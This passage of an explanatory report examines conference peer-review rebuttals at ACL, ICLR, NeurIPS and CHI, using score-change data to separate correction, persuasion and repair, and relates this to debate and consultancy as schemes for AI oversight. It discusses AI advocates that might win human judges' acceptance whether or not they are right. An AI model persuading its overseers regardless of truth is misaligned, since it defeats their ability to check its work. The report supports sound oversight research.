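# What conference rebuttals show about persuasion and correction, and what follows for debate as AI oversight

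## How a conference rebuttal works and how persuasion differs from correction

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences. A large conference accepts a paper only if other researchers, called reviewers, judge it good enough. Before the decision is final, the authors can usually write a response to the initial reviews, called a rebuttal. The reviewers may change their scores after reading it.

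The biggest of these conferences are NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, which cover machine learning; ACL is the main one for language technology. In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (Arous, Kennard and colleagues, 2026) describes ICLR as the only major AI conference that routinely publishes reviews of rejected as well as accepted papers. Anyone can therefore read thousands of cases in which people who know a piece of work thoroughly try to change the mind of someone who has spent a few hours on it. These cases are relevant to AI oversight because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems put a human in roughly the reviewer's position.

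### From first review to decision

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi et al., 2020) divides the conference review process into four stages: initial reviewing, rebuttal, discussion combined with review updates, and the final decision.

In the calendar NeurIPS published for 2026, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to read their papers and write their reviews. Each reviewer works independently at this stage and gives an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), which is the initial score. The area chair is the senior reader who weighs the reviews and rebuttal and recommends acceptance or rejection. Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first summary listing the points that could still change the outcome. On 22 July the authors saw everything and had five days to reply, with up to 10,000 characters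 for each review under the NeurIPS handbook. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the discussion continued for another week during which the authors could no longer see it. The final score is the rating a reviewer holds at the end of this process.

Other conferences use different formats. In 2026, ICML allowed one rebuttal, one follow-up from the reviewer and one more reply from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. ICLR runs a looser discussion of about three weeks, in which authors may revise the paper.

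The final scores are advice to the area chair, who can go against them. According to the NeurIPS chairs, some area chairs in 2025 fought for papers that reviewers disliked, and often won. Others found serious problems after the rebuttal that every reviewer had missed, and the conference rejected papers with high ratings as a result. Arous and colleagues interviewed 27 area chairs and found that some champion promising work, while others act like a judge and defer to whatever the reviewers agree on. When an area chair defers in this way, an author who changes the scores has more or less changed the decision.

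### Who knows what, and how much time they have

Authors know which experiments failed, which comparison they left out and why, and how fragile the main result is. A reviewer knows only what is in the paper, which at NeurIPS means nine pages of main text, and whatever else they choose to read. NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the ACL conferences, all tell reviewers that reading the supplementary material is optional. Reviewers also rate their own confidence, and a NeurIPS reviewer who picks 3 out of 5, "fairly confident", declares that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. The area chair usually knows even less. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, in *ACL’23 Peer Review Process*, warn reviewers that the area chair won't have time to read the paper as carefully as they do.

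Reviewers spend little time on each paper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes three hours per review. This is plausible because *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites a figure of 88% for the share of software engineering reviewers who spend more than two hours on a single journal paper. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in the 2026 cycle, a little over four each. At three hours per review, the average reviewer would have done about thirteen hours of volunteer work in a three-week window, while authors have typically spent months on each paper.

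The rebuttal then gives reviewers more to read. If a NeurIPS paper has four reviews and the authors use their full allowance, their answers run to 40,000 characters, or more than 6,000 words. NeurIPS asks every reviewer to read all of that, along with the other reviews and the area chair's summary, for each paper they handle. Many reviewers also have rebuttals to write for their own papers at the same time.

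### What authors want from a rebuttal

Authors want their papers accepted. Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an acceptance as evidence of good work, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, so a career can depend on a few acceptances.

Rogers and colleagues describe the official purpose of a rebuttal as making sure that the reviewers understand the paper correctly. The advice authors give one another puts more emphasis on persuasion. The guide *how to write a good paper rebuttal* quotes the computer vision researcher Devi Parikh, who compares rebuttals to debate competitions, with the reviewer roughly in the role of the opponent. Parikh writes that it is good to persuade the opponent, but more important to convince the judges "who will ultimately be making the decisions".

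This advice isn't dishonest, and an author would benefit from following it whether the reviewer misread the paper or was right.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites a survey of authors at a 2017 security conference that had no rebuttal stage. About 30% of the less experienced authors and 20% of the experienced ones felt that they could have persuaded their reviewers to accept their papers. The effects were more modest at CHI 2020, the main conference on human-computer interaction, which did have a rebuttal stage. Papers' mean scores did not change after 41% of the 2,273 rebuttals and shifted by half a point or more after 8%. Six papers moved by a full point. The two conferences serve different communities, so the comparison is loose, but the CHI figures suggest that when a score changes, it usually changes only a little.

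### Correction, persuasion and repair

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 2, complaining that it never compares its method with the standard alternative. The authors reply, and the reviewer raises the score to a 4. The change could have at least three different explanations.

A reviewer may ask for a comparison that is already in the appendix. The authors give the page number, the reviewer looks, and the score goes up. This is *correction*, a change of judgement made because the earlier one was mistaken. ACL Rolling Review says it often sees rebuttals that point reviewers to the appendix for what they asked for. The NeurIPS handbook covers the same kind of case in its guidance for area chairs on writing to authors whose paper is heading for rejection. Under that guidance, area chairs should encourage the authors to rebut "if the reservations have been made in error", and otherwise to take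 the revised work elsewhere.

Or perhaps the comparison really was missing. The authors write a fluent paragraph on why the standard alternative doesn't suit their setting. The reviewer has no time to check the claim, finds it reasonable, and raises the score. *Persuasion* is a change of judgement that the argument would have produced whether or not the earlier judgement was mistaken. By this definition, authors who are right can win by persuasion too. If the reviewer would have given way to any confident answer, then the authors with the comparison in their appendix also persuaded the reviewer, and the result was right only by luck.

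The remaining possibility is that the authors ran the missing comparison during the rebuttal period and reported the numbers. The reviewer was right about the paper as submitted and is right to raise the score now. This is *repair*, a score change that the authors earned by improving the paper. The conference's rules determine how much repair is possible. ICLR lets authors upload a revised paper. NeurIPS lets them describe new results in the rebuttal but not revise the submission, which remains the basis for the decision. Rogers and colleagues explain that ACL did not accept new experimental results in 2023. The same rise in scores would therefore mean something different at ICLR than at ACL that year.

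Reviewers make mistakes that authors can correct. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes reviewer opinions identified as incorrect through conflicts between reviewers and authors. Rebuttals most often challenge reviewers on concrete technical details, such as the experimental setup, a method's assumptions or the adequacy of its comparisons. Someone with enough time could settle many of these disputes, but reviewers seldom have that time during the discussion week, so they have to decide how far to trust the authors.

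### Other reasons for a score to move, or to stay put

A score can also change for reasons that have little to do with the rebuttal. Reviewers read one another's reviews at about the same moment as they read the authors' answer, which makes the two influences hard to pull apart. *Conformity* is moving toward the opinions of others because they hold them, not because of their evidence. Stelmakh and colleagues trace the idea to Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, in which people went along with a group's strikingly wrong judgement, sometimes while understanding perfectly well that it was wrong. A reviewer who gave a 2 and discovers that the co-reviewers, the other reviewers of the same paper, all gave it a 5 may come up to 4 without having learned anything about the paper. (If a co-reviewer's argument shows them something they had missed, that is ordinary learning and doesn't count as conformity.)

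Growing agreement is poor evidence that a group has found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Hofer and others, in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care and then discussed their assessments. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between different pairs, which should also have agreed more if they had been converging on the truth.

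*Anchoring* has the opposite effect. It means adjusting too little from one's own first estimate when new evidence arrives, and a reviewer's initial score is an obvious anchor. An anchored reviewer may admit that the comparison was in the appendix but raise the score only from 2 to 3.

Scores can also change because of *regression to the mean*, a statistical effect in which an extreme, noisy first score tends to be followed by a less extreme one. A reviewer who gave a 1 partly because they read the paper late at night will probably give a higher score on a second look, whatever the authors wrote.

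*Selective engagement* is answering some criticisms or replies and passing over others. Both authors and reviewers do it, and conferences permit some of it. ICML, for example, tells reviewers that authors are not expected to address every point. Reviewers may also not respond at all. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a count from NeurIPS 2016 in which the reviewer had posted a message in the discussion for only 30% of 13,674 reviewer-paper pairs.

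Reviewers sometimes change their scores without changing their judgement. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that reviewers were raising their scores just to end the discussion with authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. The chairs attributed this to fatigue. In the 2026 ICLR cycle, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of the papers. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. In response, the organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttal.

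### Why an author resembles an AI advocate

*Debate* and *consultancy* are set-ups for overseeing AI systems whose work a person cannot easily check. An advocate argues for a conclusion, and a judge must decide whether to accept it. In consultancy, one AI advocate argues for one answer with no opponent. In debate, two AI advocates argue for opposing answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

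An author answering a reviewer is much like an AI advocate addressing a human judge. The author knows far more about the work, wants a particular verdict whether or not the work deserves it, and chooses which facts to bring up. The reviewer knows the general field, is short of time, and depends on the author for facts that only the author has. The situation resembles consultancy more than debate, because no rival advocate argues against the author. Even the comparison with consultancy is imperfect, because the reviewer has already put a verdict in writing. Conferences produce this situation tens of thousands of times a year, with real stakes for the authors and ordinary working conditions for the reviewers, both of which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory experiment.

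### What a rate of score rises leaves open

To evaluate debate as oversight, we need to know whether the judge's acceptance depends on the advocate being right. We can describe this with two probabilities: h, the probability that a judge accepts the advocate's claim when it is right, and f, the probability that the judge accepts it when it is wrong. In a rebuttal, the claim is "this criticism is mistaken", and acceptance appears as a higher score. A good judge has a high h and a low f. If h and f are equal, the truth of the claim does not affect how likely the judge is to accept it, and every change of mind is persuasion rather than correction.

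Now suppose that a share p of the criticisms that authors contest is mistaken. The rate of score rises that an outsider observes is then

observed rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f

The first term covers mistaken criticisms that the reviewer gives up, and the second covers sound criticisms that the reviewer gives up anyway. The formula is simplified, since it treats each score as if it depended on a single contested criticism, when a real review usually contains several.

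As an illustration, with invented values for everything except the rate, let p be 0.3 and let scores rise in 23% of cases, a realistic figure for ICLR. Out of 100 contested criticisms, 30 are mistaken and 70 are sound. Two very different reviewers fit the same rate:

| Reviewer | Mistaken criticisms given up (of 30) | Sound criticisms given up (of 70) | Score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.70, f = 0.03 | 21 | 2 | 23 |
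| h = 0.23, f = 0.23 | 7 | 16 | 23 |

The reviewer in the top row is close to ideal. Nearly every score increase corrects a mistake, and authors almost never persuade this reviewer to drop a sound objection. The reviewer in the bottom row cannot tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. Sixteen of this reviewer's 23 score increases are errors that the authors induced, and 23 of the 30 mistaken criticisms remain. The two reviewers look identical in a spreadsheet of scores before and after rebuttal.

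Collecting more scores wouldn't make either row of the table more or less plausible. With a hundred thousand reviews, we could only estimate the rate of score increases more precisely, to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

Knowing p would help only in some cases, since the example already assumes a known p and is still ambiguous. But if mistaken criticisms were rarer than score rises, some of the rises would have to be undeserved. If p were 0.1, even a reviewer who gave up every mistaken criticism would account for only 10 of the 23 rises. The other 13 would have to come from the 90 sound criticisms, so f would be at least 0.14. However, the relevant p is the share of mistakes among the criticisms that authors choose to contest, which is probably higher than the share among all criticisms because authors engage selectively.

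Repairs also complicate the count. When authors fix a real flaw and the reviewer raises the score in response, the criticism was sound, so a naive tally puts the case under f, as though the authors had misled the reviewer. At a conference like ICLR, where authors can revise the paper, this could make reviewers look much more gullible than they are.

The reviewers' own explanations don't resolve the matter either. ICML asks each reviewer for a final justification that includes whether the rebuttal addressed their main concerns. Reviewers will answer yes whether the authors corrected a mistake or merely persuaded them. Arbuzov and colleagues face a similar limit with several years of ICLR ratings, because the public scores don't show how often a rebuttal corrected a mistaken review or how often it improved the paper. To separate h from f, someone has to establish which criticisms were mistaken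 without relying on the reviewer who changed the score.

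## ACL 2018: reviewers move toward their co-reviewers

Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, compiled what they believed was the first corpus from a major language-technology conference to include reviews from before and after the rebuttal for both accepted and rejected papers. They could not tell which criticisms were mistaken, so they could not measure h or f. They examined whether changes in a reviewer's score were better predicted by the authors' reply or by the co-reviewers' opinions. The co-reviewers' scores were much better predictors, which Gao and colleagues attributed to conformity. The predictive result holds up fairly well, but the conformity explanation is much less certain because several other processes would produce the same pattern in the scores.

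### The corpus

The data come from ACL 2018, where typically three reviewers each gave a paper an overall score from 1 to 6 and could revise that score after the rebuttal and discussion. The programme chairs (2018) counted 3,696 discussion messages on 1,026 papers, about two-thirds of all submissions.

The organisers asked reviewers and authors for permission to use their text. Only 31% of authors agreed, compared with 85% of reviewers, even though the "yes" box on the form was already ticked. The corpus therefore has 3,875 initial reviews of 1,538 papers, but authors' replies for only 499 papers. Authors who keep their rebuttals private may well differ from those who share them.

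After the rebuttal 245 scores went up, 248 went down and 3,377 stayed the same. The mean was 3.17 both before and after, and about 90% of the changes were of a single point. The direction of a change depended heavily on where the reviewer had started:

| Initial score | Reviews | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 22 (8%) | not possible |
| 2 | 943 | 80 (8%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 982 | 106 (11%) | 33 (3%) |
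| 4 | 1,179 | 36 (3%) | 134 (11%) |
| 5 | 471 | 1 (0.2%) | 76 (16%) |
| 6 | 13 | not possible | 2 (15%) |

Reviewers raised low scores and lowered high ones, and half of the changes were decreases. Authors write rebuttals to argue for higher scores, so if their arguments were behind most of the changes, we would expect far more increases than decreases. Some reviewers probably lowered a score because the rebuttal disappointed them, but it would be odd if that happened exactly as often as a rebuttal persuaded a reviewer to raise one.

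### Predicting who changes a score

Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep their score, given their initial review, the authors' reply to it and the other reviews of the same paper. If the model does well with the scores alone and badly with the reply alone, the scores contain more information about whether the reviewer will change their score.

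The analysis covers only papers with a rebuttal and at least three reviews in the corpus, which left 792 reviews: 80 with raised scores, 60 with lowered scores and 652 with unchanged scores. One group of features describes the scores and includes the reviewer's own initial score; the mean, minimum, maximum and spread of the co-reviewers' scores; differences such as the co-reviewers' mean minus the reviewer's own score; and the reviewers' self-rated confidence.

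The other features are the reply's length, its similarity in vocabulary to the review, and how specific, polite and convincing its sentences are. Models trained on other kinds of text rated the last three. The convincingness model, for example, was trained on about 1,200 pairs of arguments from web debate forums. When people compared pairs of sentences from real rebuttals, their majority choice matched the specificity ratings 93% of the time and the politeness ratings 87%, but the convincingness ratings only 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

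The model itself is a three-class logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into one total for each outcome, and turns the three totals into probabilities:

P(outcome c) = exp(w_c · x) / [exp(w_raise · x) + exp(w_lower · x) + exp(w_keep · x)]

Here x is the list of features and w_c is the list of weights for outcome c. Most scores never change, so Gao and colleagues discarded unchanged cases from the training data until changed and unchanged scores were equally common. They trained on nine-tenths of the reviews, tested on the rest, and repeated the procedure with 5,000 random shuffles.

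They measured success by macro F1. For a given outcome, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of actual cases that the model identifies. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average over the three outcomes, so the rare outcomes count as much as the common one. A model that always predicts "keep" gets an F1 of .903 for unchanged scores and zero for rises and falls, so its macro F1 is .301.

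| What the model sees | All papers | Borderline papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "keep") | .301 | .297 |
| The reply only | .336 | .343 |
| The scores only | .526 | .495 |
| The scores and the reply | .540 | .522 |

Adding the reply to the scores improves the result by .014 across all papers, a gain that Gao and colleagues report as small but statistically significant. The gain may be even smaller, because the F1 values for each outcome in their appendix average .541 with the scores alone.

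Even with all its features, the model predicts score increases poorly. It identifies just over half of them, and about 70% of the increases it predicts don't happen. Gao and colleagues write that the final score is "largely determined" by the reviewer's initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. The claim about the initial score is true almost by default because 87% of scores don't change, and the distance leaves most of the variation in which reviewers change their scores unexplained.

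The gap between the co-reviewers' mean score and the reviewer's own score is clearly the most useful feature. Its weight is 1.04 for raising the score and −1.27 for lowering it. No feature of the reply has a weight above 0.2 for raising the score.

### What the replies contributed

The reply seems to matter more for borderline papers, which Gao and colleagues define as having an initial average between 3 and 4.5. For these papers, the gap's weight in predicting a score increase drops to 0.86, while the weight of specificity reaches 0.29, and the weights of similarity to the review and the convincingness of the weakest sentence both exceed 0.2. They suggest that reviewers read replies more carefully when the decision may depend on them. This is plausible, since a reviewer with several papers and one week has reason to focus on those still in doubt.

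Replies that preceded a rise in score also cited particular lines and tables of the paper more often, whereas replies that preceded a fall tended to thank, agree and promise additions. This is the closest the study comes to a sign of correction, because an author correcting a misreading would point to a table. But better papers also have more good tables to point to, which could explain the pattern.

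Gao and colleagues also rated authors' answers to about 300 criticisms on a scale from 1 to 10. High-scoring answers were longer and more specific, and often disputed the criticism. Low-scoring ones were usually polite, conceded the point and made vague promises. But the raters had no formal definition of quality and scored how good an answer seemed, so an author who was wrong could have scored a 9.

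For borderline papers, the politeness of a reply's most polite sentence has almost no weight for raising the score (0.02), but a weight of −0.19 for lowering it. This suggests that politeness can protect a score but can't improve it. Gao and colleagues see this as a weakness of the rebuttal stage, because politeness is unrelated to the quality of the paper. In this report's terms, any such effect would be persuasion.

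However, the politeness score of a reply's most polite sentence may reflect length as much as politeness, because a longer reply has more chances to contain a very polite sentence. Replies averaged 373 words and punctuation marks when the reviewer's score then rose, 297 when it stayed the same and 260 when it fell. The average politeness of the sentences barely differed between these groups.

### Is it conformity?

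Gao and colleagues interpret reviewers' movement toward their co-reviewers as conformity bias. They cite Asch's experiments and a 2011 study by Lorenz and others. In the 2011 study, people answered factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and moved toward a consensus when they saw other people's answers. They became more confident, but the consensus was often further from the truth than the average of independent guesses.

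However, a reviewer who cared only about getting the score right would also move toward the co-reviewers. Suppose that a paper has a true quality q, and that each reviewer's score is q plus an independent error, with all three reviewers equally error-prone. One reviewer gives a 2 and the other two give a 4. The best estimate of q is the average:

(2 + 4 + 4) / 3 ≈ 3.3

The reviewer who gave the 2 should therefore go up by about 1.3 points after learning only the other two scores, and each reviewer who gave a 4 should come down by about 0.7. Even a reviewer who trusts their own reading twice as much as either co-reviewer's should move from 2 to 3, since (2 × 2 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3. This is information pooling, because the co-reviewers' scores are evidence about the paper from competent people who have read it.

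Reviewers seem to move too little if pooling is the standard. In the herding trial by Stelmakh and colleagues, which covered 1,544 mostly borderline papers at ICML 2020, the standard deviation of scores was about 1.11 before discussion and fell by about 0.22. Complete pooling would have brought it close to zero. The mean score rose by only 0.01. Reviewers may have good reasons to hold back, such as knowing how carefully they read the paper or expecting the area chair to do the averaging.

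One result counts against pooling. A reviewer who treats the other scores as evidence should give more weight to a confident co-reviewer than to a hesitant one, but Gao and colleagues found that confidence played no significant role. However, if self-rated confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, reviewers are right to ignore it.

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the reviewers never saw one another's scores. Suppose the reviewer who gave a 2 rereads the paper alone, with a new, independent error. On average the second reading will give q, and the best estimate of q is still 3.3. If the reviewer settles halfway between the old impression and the new one, the expected score is about 2.7. Either way, the records will show a low score moving toward two higher ones. The gap predicts the change because the co-reviewers' scores are good evidence of what the reviewer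 will think on a second reading. This explanation requires the first error to be temporary, like the effect of reading late at night. A reviewer with a lasting dislike of the topic would give the paper another 2.

The gap may also identify reviewers whom the authors corrected. Suppose the reviewer at 2 overlooked something that the two reviewers at 4 had found, and goes up to 4 after the authors point it out. The rebuttal caused this change, but the regression attributes it to the gap, because a misreading tends to produce a large gap. The features of the reply can't capture much of this effect, since none of them records whether what the authors wrote was true. The reply's small contribution to the model is therefore compatible with a fair number of corrections, at least among the score increases. Correction would be an unlikely explanation for the decreases, because authors seldom argue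 that a reviewer's score was too high.

Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the paper's use of the term "peer pressure" and to its treatment of cause and correlation. Gao, Eger and colleagues later conceded part of this in *Additional Notes* to their paper. They explain that the term covered both the co-reviewers' written arguments and the influence of their scores alone, and that the data can't separate the two. They add that area chairs often openly encouraged consensus, for example by requiring a discussion when scores were far apart. A reviewer who moved toward the co-reviewers' scores may therefore have been doing what the area chair asked.

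They suggest separating these influences by showing some reviewers only the scores and others only the comments. That would help, but it wouldn't isolate conformity, because a score alone is still evidence of a paper's quality. An experimenter would have to control whether the scores are informative, for instance by making them up, as at least one trial with expert reviewers has done.

In the original paper, Gao and colleagues proposed hiding the reviewers from one another. Reviewers would update only in response to the authors, and the area chair, who sees everything, would deal with the disagreements. Much of the case for this holds even if the reviewers are pooling their judgments rather than conforming. When reviewers at 2, 4 and 4 all move to 3.3, the area chair can no longer see that they disagreed, and gets only an average that could have been computed from the original scores. Similarly,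 whoever runs a panel of people judging an AI advocate learns more by collecting the verdicts before the judges see one another's.

If a conference hid reviewers' scores and comments from one another, a reviewer who found an error in a proof couldn't warn the others. Sharing the comments and hiding only the scores would mostly avoid this problem. A conference that hid both would at least learn whether the drift toward co-reviewers has another cause, because any drift that remained couldn't come from conformity or from pooling information.

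### How many decisions rebuttals changed

ACL accepted 49.8% of the papers on which at least one reviewer raised a score, and 7.2% of those on which at least one lowered a score. Gao and colleagues concluded that score changes have a large effect on decisions. Dershowitz and Verma reject that inference in *Rebutting Rebuttals* (Communications of the ACM), because reviewers often adjust a score to fit the decision they already expect, and papers whose scores rise are likely to have better averages anyway. Their re-analysis covers only the scores, because the organisers never released the full text of the reviews, out of concern that people had felt pressure to consent.

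Dershowitz and Verma call a rebuttal "effective" if the conference accepted the paper, the original reviewers' average rose by at least 0.1, no reviewer went down, and no above-average late review had arrived. At least one reviewer must also have moved up and *away* from the initial average. Only 24 papers (1.6% of submissions) meet all these conditions. Eight or nine of them would probably have been accepted anyway, which leaves about 1% of submissions accepted because of the rebuttal.

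The requirement that scores move away from the average is the main reason the count of successful rebuttals is so low. It excludes 64 papers on the grounds that their reviewers were probably just building consensus. But it would also exclude a reviewer who misread a paper, gave it a 2 when the others scored it higher, and raised the score to 4 after the authors pointed out the mistake. That is the most obvious kind of correction, so 1% is probably too low.

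Under looser criteria, Dershowitz and Verma still found only 31 accepted papers, 2% of submissions, whose scores had started below 4 and risen by at least half a point. Ten of these had received a more positive late review. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* cites an earlier version of their analysis as finding that acceptance was likely affected for 6.6% of papers. In the other direction, 51 rejected papers had at least an even chance of acceptance before their scores fell.

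The ACL chairs reported that reviewers changed scores or comments on 51.2% of papers with an authors' response and on 11.7% of those without one. They took this as a sign that responses have an effect, but part of the gap may arise because authors tend to skip the rebuttal when their scores are hopeless, and reviewers rarely revisit those papers. According to the same report, scores changed on 5.2% of papers averaging below 2 and on 45.8% of those averaging between 3 and 4.

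Dershowitz and Verma compared papers with similar initial averages and found no statistically significant difference between those with and without a rebuttal. They also found that reviewers changed 8% of their scores on papers without a rebuttal, compared with 13% of scores overall. Something other than the rebuttal must explain the changes on papers that had none, and presumably it explains many of the changes on the other papers too. But the comparison of papers with similar initial averages is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 348 papers without a rebuttal had an average score of only 2.4, so few of them were in the middle range, and the test could easily have missed a real effect there.

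### Other conferences

At NIPS 2016, as NeurIPS was then called, reviewers changed their scores in 1,193 of 12,154 initial reviews, just under 10%. According to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), the average change was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports changes in 29.7% of the reviews it examined, mostly by half a point. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a scale with half-points lets reviewers record smaller changes than a whole-point scale does.

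*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* cites a figure of 43% for ICML 2020, which measures how often reviewers edited the text of their review after a rebuttal, not how often they changed their scores. The figure comes from *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020). Reviewers evidently respond to rebuttals in ways that don't show up in their scores.

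CHI 2020 looks different from ACL. *The effect of rebuttals*, by the CHI 2020 programme chairs, reports that the mean score of papers with a rebuttal rose from 2.63 to 2.79. The average rose by half a point or more on 146 papers and fell by that much on 37. Pooling scores among reviewers can't explain the overall rise, because averaging leaves the mean unchanged. Some CHI authors probably did win higher scores, by correction, persuasion or repair. Dershowitz and Verma estimate that 3.7% of CHI submissions in 2020 and 3.6% in 2021 were accepted because of the rebuttal and the discussion that followed. Scores also rise more often at ICLR than at ACL, but the co-reviewers' average is again among the most important predictors of a change, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025).

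Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment by Beygelzimer and others that bears on whether the revised scores are more accurate. Two committees reviewed the same papers, and the correlation between their mean scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. As with the pairs of medical reviewers in Hofer's study, many corrections should have brought the two committees closer together, but the correlation barely rose. Widespread persuasion should probably have raised it too, since an author who argues well would have lifted the scores in both committees. If reviewers merely moved toward one another within each committee, the correlation would have stayed almost the same.

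## ICLR 2024 to 2026: how far scores move and what predicts it

Almost every ICLR score that changes goes up, whereas at ACL 2018 about as many scores fell as rose. ICLR's records are also much fuller than ACL's, and researchers have used them to estimate how much the exchange with the authors improves predictions of score changes made from the initial reviews. It improves them modestly, though the authors can still have caused a change that was predictable from those reviews.

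### What ICLR publishes and what it overwrites

ICLR publishes its reviews when authors receive them, on OpenReview, the website that runs the review process. Under ICLR's rules for 2027, authors may post any number of replies, and anyone with an OpenReview account may comment. Revised papers may include a tenth page of main text for new results, though reviewers and area chairs may ignore revisions that stray too far from the original.

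OpenReview displays only the latest version of each score, so data downloaded after the conference doesn't show what a score was before a reviewer changed it. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues saved the scores when ICLR released the reviews in 2024 and 2025, then compared them with the final ones. They have both scores for 73,231 reviews. Because of technical problems, they are missing the initial scores for fewer than 5% of papers. The other analyses below of score changes in those two years use the same archive, so their agreement with this paper on basic facts is not independent confirmation.

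Reviewers often change their scores without rewriting their reviews. If a dataset pairs the initial text with the final score, a 6 may appear beside a complaint about a missing comparison and an objection to the method. The reviewer looks lenient, but they initially gave a 3 and then changed their mind. An AI model trained on such pairs would learn to associate serious complaints with good scores.

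In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Sheng Lu measured how using final instead of initial scores affects an evaluation of language models. Four models predicted the score of each review from its text, using 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference that keeps both sets of scores. Three of the models looked more accurate against the final scores, even though the text belonged with the initial ones. The top model also changed, from Qwen3.5-27B on the initial scores, with 79% of its predictions within half a point, to the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the final scores, with 78%. Lu also lists eight studies that apply peer-review data, and five of them don't specify which version of the scores they used.

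Anyone testing an AI advocate on human judges could make the same mistake by keeping only the judges' final verdicts.

### How many scores change, and in which direction

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both scores | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Raised | 17% | 23% |
| Lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Mean score, before and after | 4.86, 5.14 | 4.78, 5.15 |

In both years reviewers scored papers 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it and 8 a clear accept. The most common change was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Raising a score from 5 to 6 is the smallest change the scale allows, but it turns a vote against the paper into a vote for it.

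These figures include papers that authors withdrew, often because of low scores. Arbuzov and colleagues left those papers out and found that reviewers raised 21.5% of scores in 2024 and 29.9% in 2025.

Scores rose 13 times for every fall in 2024 and 17 times in 2025. Pooling, conformity and regression to the mean can't easily explain this imbalance, because all three should also lower high scores. The rebuttal is the obvious candidate for what pushes scores up at ICLR. Authors argue only for higher scores, so even a reviewer who responded perfectly to good arguments would mostly raise scores. Some rises should also come from revisions that fix problems in the paper. But a reviewer can also raise a score to end a long public exchange, as the NeurIPS chairs suspected their own reviewers of doing in 2025.

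The increase between 2024 and 2025 is hard to explain by correction alone. If all the rises were corrections, reviewers would have had to correct about 40% more mistakes per review in 2025, and there is little sign that the initial reviews were that much worse. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less than in 2024 and were just as confident. Reviewers did take part in the discussion more often in 2025, so perhaps authors got many mistakes corrected that would have gone uncorrected in 2024. But more discussion could also have led reviewers to give way more often.

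Some score changes probably had nothing to do with the authors. Kargaran and colleagues found that many reviewers edited their scores, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release. Few authors could have written a rebuttal by then, but the reviewers had just gained access to their co-reviewers' opinions.

### What the scores predict

Arbuzov and colleagues compared each initial score with the average of the paper's other initial scores. For 2025, among papers that the authors did not withdraw, they found:

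| Initial score compared with co-reviewers' average | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 2 below | 43% | 0.5% |
| About 1 below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 above | 22% | 1.6% |
| About 2 above | 10% | 2.7% |
| At least 2.5 above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

As at ACL, reviewers whose initial scores were lower than their co-reviewers' were more likely to raise them. But 35% of the reviewers who already agreed with their co-reviewers also raised their scores, and their co-reviewers' initial scores can't explain those increases. They may have followed co-reviewers who were raising their own scores, but then something must have moved those co-reviewers first.

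Half of the lone critics raised their scores, but only one in twenty of the lone enthusiasts lowered theirs (bottom row). A reviewer who likes a paper far more than everyone else does should have as much reason to reconsider as one who likes it far less. One likely reason for the difference is that authors argue with the critics and not with the enthusiasts. Co-reviewers can argue for a lower score, but they have much less at stake than authors do. Consultancy has the same imbalance, because its only advocate never tells the judge that a favourable verdict is too generous.

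The scoring scale itself may explain part of the pattern. A reviewer who starts at 3 can move to any of four higher scores, while one who starts at 8 can only move up to 10, which reviewers almost never give. Scores far below the co-reviewers' average are usually also low in absolute terms, so they have more room to rise.

Kargaran and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by fitting a logistic regression to a sample of 4,000 papers, the same kind of model that Gao and colleagues used for ACL. For a rise in score, the reviewer's own initial score had the largest weight (−1.01), followed by the co-reviewers' average (0.55). The corresponding weights for keeping the score were close to zero (0.08 and 0.01).

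If Kargaran and colleagues scaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, these weights translate into odds. A reviewer who starts one standard deviation higher has about a third of the odds of raising the score rather than keeping it:

exp(−1.01 − 0.08) ≈ 0.34

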